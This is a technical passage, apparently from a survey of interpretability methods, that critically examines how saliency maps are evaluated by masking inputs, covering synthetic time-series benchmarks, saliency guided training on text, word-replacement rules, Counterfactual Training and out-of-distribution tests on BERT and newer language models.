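Synthetic data are a second case where the experimenter knows what "empty" looks like, and also knows which features are important. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) built a synthetic benchmark in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*. Each example has 50 features over 50 time steps, or 2,500 values, all filled with noise. In most layouts, they create the signal by adding 1 to a block of values for the positive class and subtracting 1 for the negative class. A network has to tell the classes apart.

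They used ten layouts. In one, the block is in the middle and covers 30 features for 30 time steps. In others, it is smaller, moves from example to example, or covers many features for a few steps ("rare time") or a few features for many steps ("rare feature"). They combined each layout with seven noise processes, from independent Gaussian draws to smoothly varying series, to make 70 datasets.

They mask a value by replacing it with noise from the process that generated the data, and they say that this avoids any shift between training and test data. The claim is too strong, for the same reason as with black pixels. Each replacement value is ordinary on its own, but no training example has a block with holes in it or consists only of noise. In smooth series, masking also creates a break at the edges of each masked stretch. In one of the processes, every value is 0.9 times the previous one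 plus a standard Gaussian draw. Neighbouring values then typically differ by about 1, while an unrelated draw from the same process would differ from its neighbour by about 3.

#### Precision and recall

Because the positions of the signal are known, the benchmark can score a map without relying on a network's reaction to masked inputs. Precision asks how much of the saliency in the top-ranked values falls on the signal. Recall asks how much of the saliency on the signal the top-ranked values include. Both weight each value by its saliency R:

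precision = (sum of R over top-ranked signal values) / (sum of R over all top-ranked values)

recall = (sum of R over top-ranked signal values) / (sum of R over all signal values)

Suppose the top-ranked values have saliencies of 5, 3 and 2, and only the first two lie on the signal. Precision is then 8/10. If the signal values further down the ranking have a total saliency of 4, recall is 8/12. Neither calculation uses the replacement value.

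Ismail and colleagues set the cut-off by share of total saliency instead of by number of values. They take the top values that together hold 10 per cent of the total saliency, then 20 per cent, and so on, and compute the area under each curve. As a control, they shuffle the saliency scores of a randomly chosen method.

These measures compare the map with the signal in the data, but the network may not use all of that signal. If the network relies on a small part of the block, an accurate map can have low recall.

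#### Steep falls with poor maps

The benchmark shows that the accuracy curve is not a reliable measure of saliency map quality, even with a well-chosen replacement value. The table gives results on the middle-block layout for a temporal convolutional network, which slides filters along the time axis. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, and DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT scores over several references.

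| Map | Area under the accuracy curve (lower is better) | Precision (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 64.0 | 0.300 |
| Gradient | 64.9 | 0.328 |
| DeepSHAP | 68.3 | 0.344 |

The two measures rank the three maps in opposite orders. The differences are small, but Ismail and colleagues found more broadly that, in most cases, the methods with the steepest falls had the lowest precision and recall.

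One likely reason is that the cut-off is a share of the total saliency. Ten per cent of the saliency covers 250 of the 2,500 values if a map spreads it evenly, but may cover only 25 if the map concentrates it. With the evenly spread map, the first step then masks ten times as many values, and accuracy falls faster.

Redundancy can also keep accuracy high after important pixels are replaced. Suppose a classifier adds up the 900 values of the middle block and looks at the sign of the total. With independent Gaussian noise, the total has a standard deviation of 30. If fresh noise replaces 810 of the values, the remaining 90 still shift the total by 90, or three standard deviations, and the classifier is right 99.9 per cent of the time. Even with a perfect saliency map, accuracy would hardly fall until nine tenths of the signal had gone.

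#### Results by architecture

Ismail and colleagues used the ten layouts to test saliency guided training on four kinds of network. These included an LSTM, which reads a series step by step and carries a memory forward, an LSTM with input-cell attention, which also has access to the inputs from other time steps, and a transformer, which weighs all time steps against one another. All four classified at least 99 per cent of the test examples correctly on every layout, with and without saliency guided training, so differences in accuracy cannot explain differences in the maps.

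The table shows the areas under the precision and recall curves minus those of the random-order control, averaged over the ten layouts. A value of 0 means no better than chance.

| Network | Map | Precision, ordinary | Precision, saliency guided | Recall, ordinary | Recall, saliency guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Gradient | −0.112 | −0.118 | −0.017 | 0.019 |
| LSTM | Integrated gradients | −0.083 | −0.024 | 0.062 | 0.122 |
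| LSTM with input-cell attention | Gradient | 0.061 | 0.118 | 0.075 | 0.136 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | Integrated gradients | 0.188 | 0.245 | 0.185 | 0.198 |
| Temporal convolutional network | Gradient | 0.106 | 0.169 | 0.126 | 0.171 |
| Temporal convolutional network | Integrated gradients | 0.233 | 0.291 | 0.191 | 0.211 |
| Transformer | Gradient | −0.054 | −0.062 | 0.102 | 0.104 |
| Transformer | Integrated gradients | 0.061 | 0.044 | 0.182 | 0.176 |

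The gains are clearest for the convolutional network and the LSTM with input-cell attention. For the plain LSTM with ordinary training, all six types of saliency map tested had below-chance precision on every layout. Saliency guided training raised the precision of integrated gradients above chance on five of the ten layouts but did not improve the precision of the plain gradient.

Saliency guided training lowered the transformer's average precision across the layouts for five of the six map types and raised it only from −0.040 to −0.032 for the sixth, DeepLIFT. The highest average, 0.069, came from ordinary training with Gradient SHAP, a relative of integrated gradients that uses several noisy references. Saliency guided training cut it to 0.023. Average recall rose by less than 0.002 for two map types and fell for the other four; DeepSHAP's fell from 0.101 to 0.065. These figures hardly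 support Ismail and colleagues' claim that the training improved the transformer's recall.

Precision and recall are stronger evidence than the MNIST areas because they do not use a replacement value in the test. The choice of that value therefore cannot explain the convolutional network's gains or the transformer's losses. It is unclear how much the result depends on tuning, because the share of masked values in training differed between networks and layouts.

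In the "positional" layouts, the class depends on where the signal is, not on its value, so a gap can again be informative. If the signal comes early for one class and late for the other, an early stretch of plain noise is evidence for the late class. The benchmark counts only the signal as informative, so a map that marks the empty stretch loses precision even though the stretch is evidence. On the layout where the class depends on the time of the signal, saliency guided training lowered the convolutional network's precision with DeepSHAP from 0.237 to 0.035. The informative gap may be part of the reason, but on the same layout the precision of the LSTM with input-cell attention rose from 0.248 to 0.316.

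Recorded time series rarely have a known empty distribution. A reading of 0 can mean an ordinary temperature, a broken sensor or, on a heart monitor, an emergency, and the average of a series can be just as meaningful. Only someone who specified the noise process can draw replacements from it.

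## Training text models by repeating the previous high-salience word

Text has no equivalent of MNIST's black background. Range resampling doesn't suit it either, because a random draw between the lowest and highest values of an embedding would usually give a vector that belongs to no word. For language tasks, Ismail and colleagues therefore replace each masked word with the nearest high-salience word before it. Their reasons are that this keeps the text the same length and gives the salient words more emphasis.

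### The rule on one sentence

The rule takes four steps:

1. Score every word by its gradient.
2. Mark the lowest-scoring k per cent of the words as masked.
3. Read the text from left to right and remember the latest word that is not masked.
4. At each masked place, write the remembered word.

Suppose "thin", "acting" and "shines" have the highest scores in the review "the plot is thin but the acting shines". Masking 60 per cent of its eight words, rounded up, hides the other five.

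| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | the | plot | is | thin | but | the | acting | shines |
| Masked copy | ? | ? | ? | thin | thin | thin | acting | shines |

The copy replaces "but", the word that shifts the review towards praise, with a second "thin". This puts "thin" directly before "acting", so a network that processes words in order could treat it as a criticism of the acting. Training still penalises the network if its outputs for the copy and the original differ.

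The rule does not determine the first three positions, because no high-salience word comes before them. A programmer could leave "the plot is" unchanged, copy "thin" back into them or insert blanks. In Python, index -1 returns the last item in a list, so a careless loop might write "shines" there.

This gap matters more in short texts. If the kept tokens (words or pieces of words) are scattered at random, a 774-token film review with 60 per cent masked has an average of 1.5 masked tokens before the first kept one. A 16-token text with 70 per cent masked has an average of 2.4, which is 15 per cent of its length.

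Sentence pairs raise a similar problem. Suppose the first sentence is "A man plays guitar", the second is "The man is asleep", and the salient words are "guitar" and "asleep". If the program treats the pair as one sequence, the second sentence becomes "guitar guitar guitar asleep". Both sentences now contain "guitar", which they did not in the original pair, and shared words can be a cue that one sentence follows from the other. Restarting the rule at the second sentence avoids this, but then the words before "asleep", like those before "guitar", have no previous salient word to replace them.

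The instructions in Ismail and colleagues' GitHub repository list commands for MNIST but not for text, so they don't settle either case.

### The four rejected rules

Ismail and colleagues also tried four other rules, shown here on the same sentence.

| Rule | Masked copy |
|---|---|
| Removal | thin acting shines |
| Unknown-word token | (unknown) (unknown) (unknown) thin (unknown) (unknown) acting shines |
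| Separator token | (separator) (separator) (separator) thin (separator) (separator) acting shines |
| Random word from the vocabulary | river seven under thin cup walks acting shines |

They found that previous-word substitution gave the best results across their three datasets. Their supplement reports this without a table of scores, so readers can't tell how much better it did, which measure decided the comparison, or whether it did best on every dataset. They add that the best replacement rule may depend on the dataset, and they leave finding it to future work.

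The rejected rules have plausible weaknesses. At the masking rates used in these experiments, removal shortens the text from 327 tokens to about 65 on one dataset. Random words can add evidence, since the vocabulary includes "awful" and "superb". The two special tokens depend on their vectors. The experiments used word vectors from GloVe, a fixed table that gives each word one vector based on the words it tends to appear near. Ordinary text contains no placeholders for missing words, so GloVe has little basis for giving a placeholder a neutral vector.

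### What repetition adds to the penalty

A simple classifier illustrates a drawback of emphasis. Suppose it adds up a weight for each word: −1.5 for "thin", 0.5 for "acting", 2.0 for "shines" and 0 for every other word. The probability of a positive review is 1/(1 + e^(−sum)). The original sentence has a sum of 1.0 and a probability of 0.73.

In the masked copy, "thin" counts three times. If the first three places keep their original words, the sum is

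3 × (−1.5) + 0.5 + 2.0 = −2.0

and the probability falls to 0.12. The KL penalty is then about 1.0, even though the classifier already ignores every word that the mask hid. Removal would leave the sum at 1.0 and give a penalty of 0.

Range resampling, by contrast, adds no penalty for masked pixels with a weight of 0 in a linear image model. With previous-word substitution, the change in the sum is

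change = the sum over masked places of (weight of the copied word − weight of the masked word)

so the penalty also acts on the words that the map called important. Training can lower it by shrinking the weight of "thin", or by teaching a more flexible network to respond to whether a word occurs instead of how often. The extra emphasis also goes to whichever salient word happens to precede the longest run of unimportant ones. In the example, "thin" gains two copies and "shines", the most influential word, gains none.

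Removal does better in this calculation, but repetition did better in the experiments. The calculation uses a sum of weights, whereas the network reads words in sequence and may be affected more by shortened text than by the distortion from repeats. This remains a guess without the scores for each rule.

### Datasets and accuracy

Ismail and colleagues used three datasets from ERASER. The task in Movie Reviews is to classify a review as positive or negative. In FEVER, it is to decide whether source texts support or refute a claim; DeYoung and colleagues left out claims with too little evidence for either. In e-SNLI, it is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The classifier was a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the text once from each end, with the GloVe vectors as input.

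| Dataset | Average tokens | Masked in training (%) | Test examples | Ordinary training (% correct) | Saliency guided (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | 774 | 60 | 200 | 88.90 | 89.80 |
| FEVER | 327 | 80 | 6,111 | 72.34 | 72.55 |
| e-SNLI | 16 | 70 | 16,429 | 90.26 | 90.68 |

Accuracy rose very slightly on all three datasets, with about 2 more reviews, 13 more claims and 69 more sentence pairs classified correctly. The copies also contain a lot of repetition because of the masking rates. If the kept words are scattered at random, each one fills on average 2.5 places in a film review, 3.4 in an e-SNLI pair and 5 in a FEVER text.

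### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The next table gives the scores of three saliency maps under ordinary and saliency guided training. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better. Each score combines ERASER's five cut-offs, which range from 1 to 50 per cent of the tokens.

| Dataset | Map | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | Gradient | 0.200 → 0.240 | 0.042 → 0.013 |
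| Movie Reviews | Integrated gradients | 0.265 → 0.306 | 0.054 → 0.002 |
| Movie Reviews | SmoothGrad | 0.198 → 0.256 | 0.034 → 0.008 |
| Movie Reviews | Random order | 0.056 | 0.294 |
| FEVER | Gradient | 0.007 → 0.008 | 0.012 → 0.011 |
| FEVER | Integrated gradients | 0.008 → 0.009 | 0.005 → 0.004 |
| FEVER | SmoothGrad | 0.007 → 0.008 | 0.006 → 0.006 |
| FEVER | Random order | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| e-SNLI | Gradient | 0.117 → 0.126 | 0.420 → 0.387 |
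| e-SNLI | Integrated gradients | 0.099 → 0.104 | 0.461 → 0.419 |
| e-SNLI | SmoothGrad | 0.117 → 0.118 | 0.476 → 0.455 |
| e-SNLI | Random order | 0.058 | 0.366 |

The results are clearest on Movie Reviews. Comprehensiveness rose by 15 to 29 per cent, depending on the map, and sufficiency fell almost to 0. All three maps did far better than random order on both measures. However, the test set has only 200 reviews, and the scores don't include the spread across training runs.

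On FEVER, hardly anything changed the network's output. Keeping only about three random words from a text of 327 tokens lowered the probability by just 0.003 on average. This would happen if the network's probabilities stayed close to one half, which leaves little confidence to lose. Differences of 0.001 between maps are at the limit of the rounding, so they can't be used to rank the maps.

#### Random words with better sufficiency

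On FEVER and e-SNLI, random order has a better sufficiency score than every saliency map, with either kind of training. On e-SNLI, the best map scored 0.387 and random order scored 0.366 (lower is better). Ismail and colleagues comment only on the lack of a clear improvement in sufficiency on these two datasets. They suggest that cutting a text down to a few words may itself mislead the network, as an adversarial change would.

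In a 16-token input, the top 1, 5 and 10 per cent each come to fewer than two tokens, which could well explain why all the e-SNLI scores are so poor. A contradiction usually needs evidence from both sentences, and DeYoung and colleagues report that annotators had to mark at least one word in each. But the random-order control keeps just as few words, so shortening alone can't explain why random words did better.

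The kind of word may matter. Gradients identify words that the output is sensitive to, and a word such as "asleep" may make the network strongly favour the wrong class when the sentence it contradicts is missing. Random words are often "a" or "the" and may leave the network closer to its default answer. Recording the probabilities of all three classes would test this explanation.

The e-SNLI maps were still about twice as good as random order on comprehensiveness. Removing the words they ranked highest changed the output, but those words alone were not enough to produce it.

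#### Two networks with different limits

The gains on Movie Reviews come from comparing two networks whose scores may have different possible ranges. Suppose both networks give a probability of 0.5 once the evidence is removed. A network that starts at 0.95 can drop by 0.45, but one that starts at 0.75 can drop by only 0.25, however good its saliency map is.

*Normalized AOPC* (2024) examined the highest and lowest possible scores for six text models on short film-review sentences, using the area over the curve (AOPC) to combine the cut-offs. These limits differed notably between models and between inputs, so the paper recommends rescaling the scores before comparing models. Finding the limits exactly gave almost the same rankings as beam search, which needs less computation because it follows only the most promising candidates. Without rescaling, part of the rise in comprehensiveness could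 come from a more confident network instead of a better map.

### Sufficiency as a training target

Sufficiency has a further weakness as evidence for saliency guided training, because the training penalty rewards almost the same behaviour that the sufficiency test measures. On Movie Reviews, the penalty rewards the network for giving the same output when only the top 40 per cent of the words remain and repeats replace the rest, while the test has a cut-off at 50 per cent. On FEVER, training keeps the top 20 per cent, which is also one of the test's cut-offs.

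Unlike the ordinary network, the saliency guided network was also trained on many texts made up only of salient words. The test removes the other words instead of replacing them, so its inputs do not exactly match the training copies, but "thin acting shines" is still closer to "thin thin thin acting shines" than to a normal sentence. The fall in sufficiency on Movie Reviews may therefore come partly from training on lists of keywords.

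*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a deliberate attempt to inflate both scores on ERASER datasets. It trains a second network, a "case detector", alongside each classifier to recognise the kind of input that the test presents. Saliency guided training is not designed to inflate the scores, but in both cases the scores depend on how the network behaves on masked text, which can change without the map becoming more accurate. With saliency guided training, comprehensiveness is less susceptible to this problem because the training copies never leave out the most important words.

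### Why the rule does not suit tests

Repeating salient words does limited harm in training, but it can make a deletion test misleading. Suppose a saliency map for "a brilliant, moving film" ranks "moving" first and "brilliant" second. Replacing "moving" with the previous high-salience word gives "a brilliant, brilliant film", which may raise the predicted probability that the review is positive. The map would then look wrong about "moving" because the replacement word is also praise.

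A tester could instead replace each masked word with the previous low-salience word. Replacing "thin", "acting" and "shines" this way in the earlier review would give "the plot is is but the the the". This removes the evidence, but it is a different rule from repeating the previous high-salience word, and the result is unlike the text a model usually sees.

Previous-word substitution can make a weak explanation look complete in a sufficiency test. Suppose a classifier adds up word weights, as before, and a six-word review starts with a word of weight 1, followed by five words of weight 0.3 each.

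| Input | Sum | Probability | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 2.5 | 0.92 | |
| First word alone | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| First word written six times | 6.0 | 1.00 | −0.07 |

Removing words shows that the first word supplies less than half of the evidence. Repetition instead gives a negative score, as if the word alone were more convincing than the whole review. Ismail and colleagues avoid both problems by removing words in their tests, following the ERASER definitions.

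### Later work on transformers

Nobody appears to have published a test of previous-word substitution on transformers, which have largely replaced LSTMs in text classification. The LSTM result may not carry over to them. BERT, a widely used transformer, was pretrained to predict words hidden behind a mask token, so a placeholder is closer to its training data than to that of a classifier built on GloVe.

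The closest work is *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (Li, He and colleagues, 2023). Its method, REGEX, masks the tokens with the lowest integrated-gradients scores and trains BERT's attention weights to match those scores, for both the original and the masked text. REGEX also uses two techniques to make the network more robust to small changes. The paper doesn't name the replacement value, and it mentions saliency guided training only as a comparison the researchers could have run.

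They mask far less than Ismail and colleagues. Rates of 15 to 20 per cent worked best on short film-review sentences, and they warn that higher rates can add noise. Masking seems to contribute little to their results. With DeepLIFT saliency maps, comprehensiveness on the same sentences was 0.52 for the full method, 0.44 without the masking and attention matching, and 0.17 without the robustness techniques.

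*Token Masking Improves Transformer-Based Text Classification* (2025) replaces each token with a mask token at a fixed probability, without using saliency. According to the paper's derivation, this training minimises the average loss over randomly masked versions of each text. Random masking at the same rate would be a useful control for any saliency-based rule, because it could show whether a gain comes from choosing low-salience words or from training on incomplete text.

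Li, He and colleagues also show why each network needs its own random-order control. They report a rescaled sufficiency score, where higher is better. On reviews of musical instruments, REGEX raised the score of integrated gradients from 0.17 to 0.58, but it also raised the score of randomly chosen tokens from 0.16 to 0.52. Most of the gain therefore came from the network becoming better at classifying fragments of text, whichever words they contained, rather than from a better map. Ismail and colleagues give only one random score per dataset for their two networks, so their sufficiency gains on film reviews could have the same explanation.

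## Removing words when testing explanations of text models

Ismail and colleagues replaced each masked word with the previous word during training but deleted words from the text in their tests. Transformers allow other kinds of removal, such as hiding a word but leaving its position in the sentence empty, because they represent a word's position separately from its identity.

### Five ways to hide a word

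| Method | What the network receives | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting out | A shorter text | Later words move forward, and separate words become neighbours |
| MASK token | A placeholder at the word's position | Other words can still draw information from the placeholder |
| Zero vector | Zeros instead of the word's embedding | No real word has this embedding |
| Blocking attention | The full text, but no token can use the hidden word | The position numbers have a gap |
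| Input marginalisation | Many versions of the text, each with a plausible word in the gap | The new words bring their own meaning |

Blocking acts on attention, the step in which the model computes a weighted average of information from other tokens for each token. Suppose the weights for one token are 0.5 on "not", 0.3 on "very" and 0.2 on "good". If the experimenter blocks "not", its weight becomes 0 and the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4, so the weights still add up to 1.

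"Zero" is ambiguous for text models too. In BERT's vocabulary, token number 0 is the padding token, which fills up short texts in a batch and has its own embedding. Some papers that report replacing words with zero inserted this token instead of a vector of zeros.

### Averaging over plausible words

*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) proposed averaging because a fixed placeholder can make an unimportant word look important. The paper's classifier gave "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowered the probability to 0.890, although the comma has no bearing on the sentiment.

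Input marginalisation hides one word, asks BERT which words could stand in the gap, and averages the classifier's output f over them:

F(text without the word) = the sum over candidates w of p(w | other words) × f(text with w in the gap)

This is the average that Covert and colleagues recommend, applied to a single word. The word's score is the log-odds of the original output minus the log-odds of F. In the example, replacing the comma with "not" lowers the probability to 0.457, but BERT gives "not" a likelihood of only 0.002, so this replacement lowers the average by about 0.001.

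BERT has 30,522 candidates for each gap. Kim and colleagues kept only those with a likelihood above 0.00001, 791 on average, and the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.9999 with the scores from the full list. Words that annotators had tagged as neutral received an average score of 0.053, compared with 0.175 when padding filled the gaps. The method also did best in a deletion test that filled the gaps with words from BERT.

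*Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) showed that this last result depended on the test. It compared four maps, each of which scores a word by how much the output changes when only that word is missing. The table gives the areas under the deletion curve (lower is better) on SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences.

| How the test removes words | Map by marginalisation | Map by padding token | Map by unknown-word token | Map by cutting out |
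|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting out | 0.4732 | 0.4374 | 0.4464 | 0.4241 |
| BERT's most likely word | 0.4922 | 0.4970 | 0.5047 | 0.5065 |

The map made by deleting words performs best when the test also deletes words, and worst when the test fills the gaps with BERT. The marginalisation map performs worst with deletion and best with BERT. A map therefore has an advantage in a test that uses its own replacement method, so a comparison of maps needs at least one test with a replacement method that none of the maps used.

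Pham and colleagues also found that the average can hide the importance of predictable words. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives "hot" a likelihood of 0.9997. Almost the whole average comes from the original sentence, so the classifier's probability can change by at most 0.0003, however much the classifier relies on "hot". The score stayed near zero even when they randomised the classifier's final layer. Predictable words are common, since BERT guessed the missing word correctly about 49 per cent of the time on film-review sentences and 60 per cent on e-SNLI. Marginalisation measures what a word adds to the words around it, which can be very little even when the classifier relies heavily on that word.

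Realistic replacements matter more when more words are missing. Removing a single word lowered accuracy by 3.5 percentage points on the film-review sentences and 4.9 on e-SNLI. Removing about half of the words, as deletion, sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests often do, lowered it by 16.4 and 25.7 points.

### The 2021 comparison

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared all five methods on the same networks. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, a related transformer, on SST-2 and on SNLI, the sentence-pair task that e-SNLI is based on, with ten random seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They then removed 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the words at random and measured accuracy. They used no saliency maps, so the results concern only the replacement.

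Blocking attention and using the MASK token worked best. The better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 1.6 points for BERT on SNLI, 2.4 for BERT on SST-2, 4.7 for RoBERTa on SST-2 and 5.5 for RoBERTa on SNLI. For BERT on SST-2, the zero vector was up to 10.5 points worse than the MASK token. Marginalisation was often more than 10 points behind the best method.

The comparison between marginalisation and the other four methods is unfair. For the other four, Hase and colleagues classified ten randomly masked copies of each text and took the majority vote. Marginalisation was too slow for this, so they used one random mask per text. Voting alone can raise accuracy a lot. If each copy had a 70 per cent chance of being classified correctly in a two-class task, and the errors were independent, the majority of ten would be right about 90 per cent of the time. Errors on copies of the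 same text are not independent, so the real advantage was smaller, but Hase and colleagues do not estimate it in the appendix that describes the procedure.

#### Familiarity or remaining evidence

Hase and colleagues treat accuracy as a proxy for how familiar the masked texts are to the network. Because they removed the same proportions of words with each method, they attribute differences in accuracy to unfamiliar inputs. But the methods also leave the classifier different evidence. Cutting "only" out of "not only good" gives "not good", which is ordinary English with the opposite meaning. A classifier that labels it negative then counts as wrong, like one that reads an altered 8 as a 3. Blocking attention to "only" at least leaves a gap between the two remaining words.

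Marginalisation has a similar problem when most words are missing. BERT may complete "The film was" with praise or with criticism, and either sentence looks normal. Accuracy could then be low because the filled-in words mislead the classifier, even though the text is familiar to it. The accuracy gaps are therefore a good guide to which replacement disturbs a classifier least, but a weaker one to which produces the most familiar input.

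### How the random seed can enter an explanation

Hase and colleagues consider the usual objection to unfamiliar inputs, that they mix the effects of lost information and distribution shift, too weak. They argue that when an experimenter replaces some words and a trained network's output changes, the replacement is clearly the cause. Asking what the network would have done if the masked text had been familiar means asking about a different network, trained on different data.

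Hase and colleagues' own objection is that masking words can produce an explanation that conveys something other than what its readers expect. People take a word's importance to reflect what the network learned about that word from data. But if the masked text is unlike anything in the training data, the output also depends on the random starting weights, the order of the training examples and the designer's settings. Hase and colleagues call such an explanation socially misaligned, a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg.

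They illustrate this with a BERT classifier that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To explain its output for "superb", the experimenter replaces the word with MASK. Every masked input is now the same, a lone MASK token, so each explanation has the form

importance of a word = f(word) − f(MASK)

The dictionary has no entry for MASK, so the training data do not determine f(MASK). Suppose two networks with different seeds both give "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but the first gives MASK 0.50 and the second gives it 0.90. The importance of "superb" is then 0.45 in the first network and 0.05 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

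The example shows that the seed can affect an explanation, but not that the effect is large in longer texts, where the remaining words also shape the output. Hase and colleagues leave the size of the effect to future work, though it would be easy to measure by comparing one map across the ten seeds.

### Counterfactual Training

Hase and colleagues propose training the model on masked texts before any test, so that the masked texts in the test resemble its training data. Their method, Counterfactual Training, adds a masked copy of every text to each training batch, with the same label as the original. The copy keeps a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the words. Saliency guided training instead uses gradients to choose which words to mask, and trains the model to give consistent outputs for the original and masked texts.

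A masked text can keep its original label in training even if the masked words decided that label. A review whose only critical word is masked is still labeled "negative", but over many examples the network does best by predicting how often each label goes with the visible words. If it does this well, its output for a masked text is close to the average over hidden words in Covert and colleagues' formula, without needing a language model to propose the words.

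The accuracy cost on complete texts was 0.7 percentage points on average:

| Dataset | Task | Ordinary training (% correct) | Counterfactual Training (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Relation between two sentences | 85.84 | 85.08 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a passage | 74.16 | 73.76 |
| FEVER | Fact checking | 89.66 | 89.72 |
| Evidence Inference | Effects of medical treatments | 58.81 | 57.35 |
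| SST-2 | Sentiment of a sentence | 92.89 | 92.43 |
| MultiRC | Questions about a longer passage | 68.96 | 67.76 |

Training on masked texts raised accuracy on masked SNLI texts by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between replacement methods. The largest remaining difference that Hase and colleagues mention is 2.2 points, between blocking attention and using the zero vector with 80 per cent of the words missing. Since the same amount of text was missing before and after this training, much of the earlier loss in accuracy can't have come from missing evidence alone. But part of the gain may come from the network's practice at classifying fragments.

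#### Lower scores for the explanations

Explanations often scored worse after Counterfactual Training. The table shows sufficiency (lower is better) and comprehensiveness (higher is better) on SNLI, in percentage points. LIME fits a linear model to the network's outputs on many masked copies of the input. Anchors looks for a few words that nearly always preserve the prediction. Random search tries many sets of words and keeps the set with the best score. Hase and colleagues introduced parallel local search, which improves ten random sets by swapping words.

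| Method | Sufficiency, ordinary → counterfactual | Comprehensiveness, ordinary → counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 43.8 → 32.9 | 34.0 → 43.2 |
| LIME | 20.0 → 27.1 | 82.2 → 75.3 |
| Anchors | 11.9 → 31.0 | 55.7 → 48.9 |
| Random search | −1.5 → 15.4 | 87.4 → 84.6 |
| Parallel local search | −1.7 → 14.2 | 88.0 → 86.2 |

With ordinary training, the search methods found a few words that made the network slightly more confident than the full text did. Hase and colleagues attribute this to the network's erratic outputs on unfamiliar inputs, which make it easy for a search to find a subset that sends the probability to 0 or 1. After Counterfactual Training, a few words no longer made the network more confident than the full text did on SNLI. On BoolQ, the comprehensiveness of random search fell from 55.8 to 31.6.

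The order of the methods also changed. Anchors had better sufficiency than LIME on the ordinary networks but worse on the retrained ones. Integrated gradients improved on both measures but remained the weakest of the five. Rankings on ordinary networks may therefore partly reflect how well each method exploits unfamiliar inputs.

#### Which network the explanation describes

Hase and colleagues' argument against the older objection also applies to their own remedy. Training on masked texts produces a different network, and explanations of it may not hold for the original. For instance, learning from copies with 95 per cent of the words missing might make the network rely more on single informative words and less on how words combine, even if its accuracy is similar to the original's.

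They answer that people should use the retrained network itself. Some other proposals train a separate network only to evaluate explanations, but here the network being explained also makes the predictions. They add that preferring ordinary networks for their better scores would be a mistake, because those scores partly reflect behaviour that nobody trained. This is a good answer for someone who has yet to train a classifier and can accept a loss of 0.7 points. It doesn't help an auditor who has to explain a network already in use, and who therefore has to choose a less disruptive replacement or correct the outputs after masking.

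Training also matches testing only approximately, because training masks words at random while a test masks the words that a map selects. Hase and colleagues estimate that using real explanations in training could multiply the number of forward passes by up to 1,000.

Later work supports the basic idea. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) also mixes masked and complete texts in fine-tuning. It reports that ordinarily fine-tuned models did worse on fully masked texts than always picking the most common class, so the placeholders were misleading them. Models fine-tuned on both kinds of text did not have this problem, and most lost no accuracy on complete texts, though training took roughly twice as many epochs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful only if the model was trained on the kind of altered input that the explanation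 uses.

### Large language models

The 2021 recommendation to block attention or insert MASK is based on BERT and RoBERTa, whose pretraining included filling in masked words. Most current language models are instead trained to predict the next token of ordinary text. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) measured how unusual masked sentences are for one such model, Gemma-2b. They called a sentence out-of-distribution if it was less likely under the model than 99 per cent of the original sentences, a threshold that about 1 per cent of unaltered text would also meet.

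The table gives the percentage of altered SST-2 sentences that exceed this limit for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2b. Three saliency maps were used to choose which words to alter, and the figures are averages over altering 10 to 50 per cent of the tokens.

| Replacement | Words chosen by gradient (%) | Words chosen by erasing one at a time (%) | Words chosen by KernelSHAP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
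| Unknown-word token | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.8 |
| MASK token | 94.8 | 93.3 | 98.5 |
| Blocking attention | 80.9 | 62.6 | 74.1 |
| Cutting out | 19.9 | 32.8 | 81.4 |
| Rewriting by a second model (Pythia-1.4B) | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The two methods that did best in 2021 both produced mostly unfamiliar text here. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) nevertheless says that a MASK token in the prompt causes no out-of-distribution artefacts. This has to be measured for each model, and the measurement on Gemma-2b contradicts it.

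After fine-tuning on SST-2, almost no altered sentence exceeded the limit, whatever the replacement. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that fine-tuned models are less sensitive to such damage. But they also cite evidence that fine-tuning erodes a model's general knowledge of language, which is needed to detect odd sentences. Fine-tuning may therefore have lowered the rates by making odd sentences harder to detect, as well as by making the classifier more robust.

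#### Zero vectors and padding on the same models

In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) ran one of the few recent tests with two replacements. They introduced several gradient-based maps, including Fisher Scope, which scores a token by its influence on the whole list of next-word probabilities, and Temperature Scope, which scores a token by its influence on the model's confidence. They replaced the top 5, 10 and 20 per cent of tokens, first with zero vectors and then with padding tokens, and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next word fell. A larger fall indicates a better map. The table shows this fall for three of their twelve combinations of model and task.

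| Map | Gemma-3 4B, translation: zero → padding | Gemma-3 1B, last word of a story: zero → padding | Qwen2.5 3B, last word of a story: zero → padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.18 → 0.14 | 0.42 → 0.63 | 0.29 → 0.54 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.34 → 0.42 | 0.69 → 0.81 | 1.39 → 1.80 |
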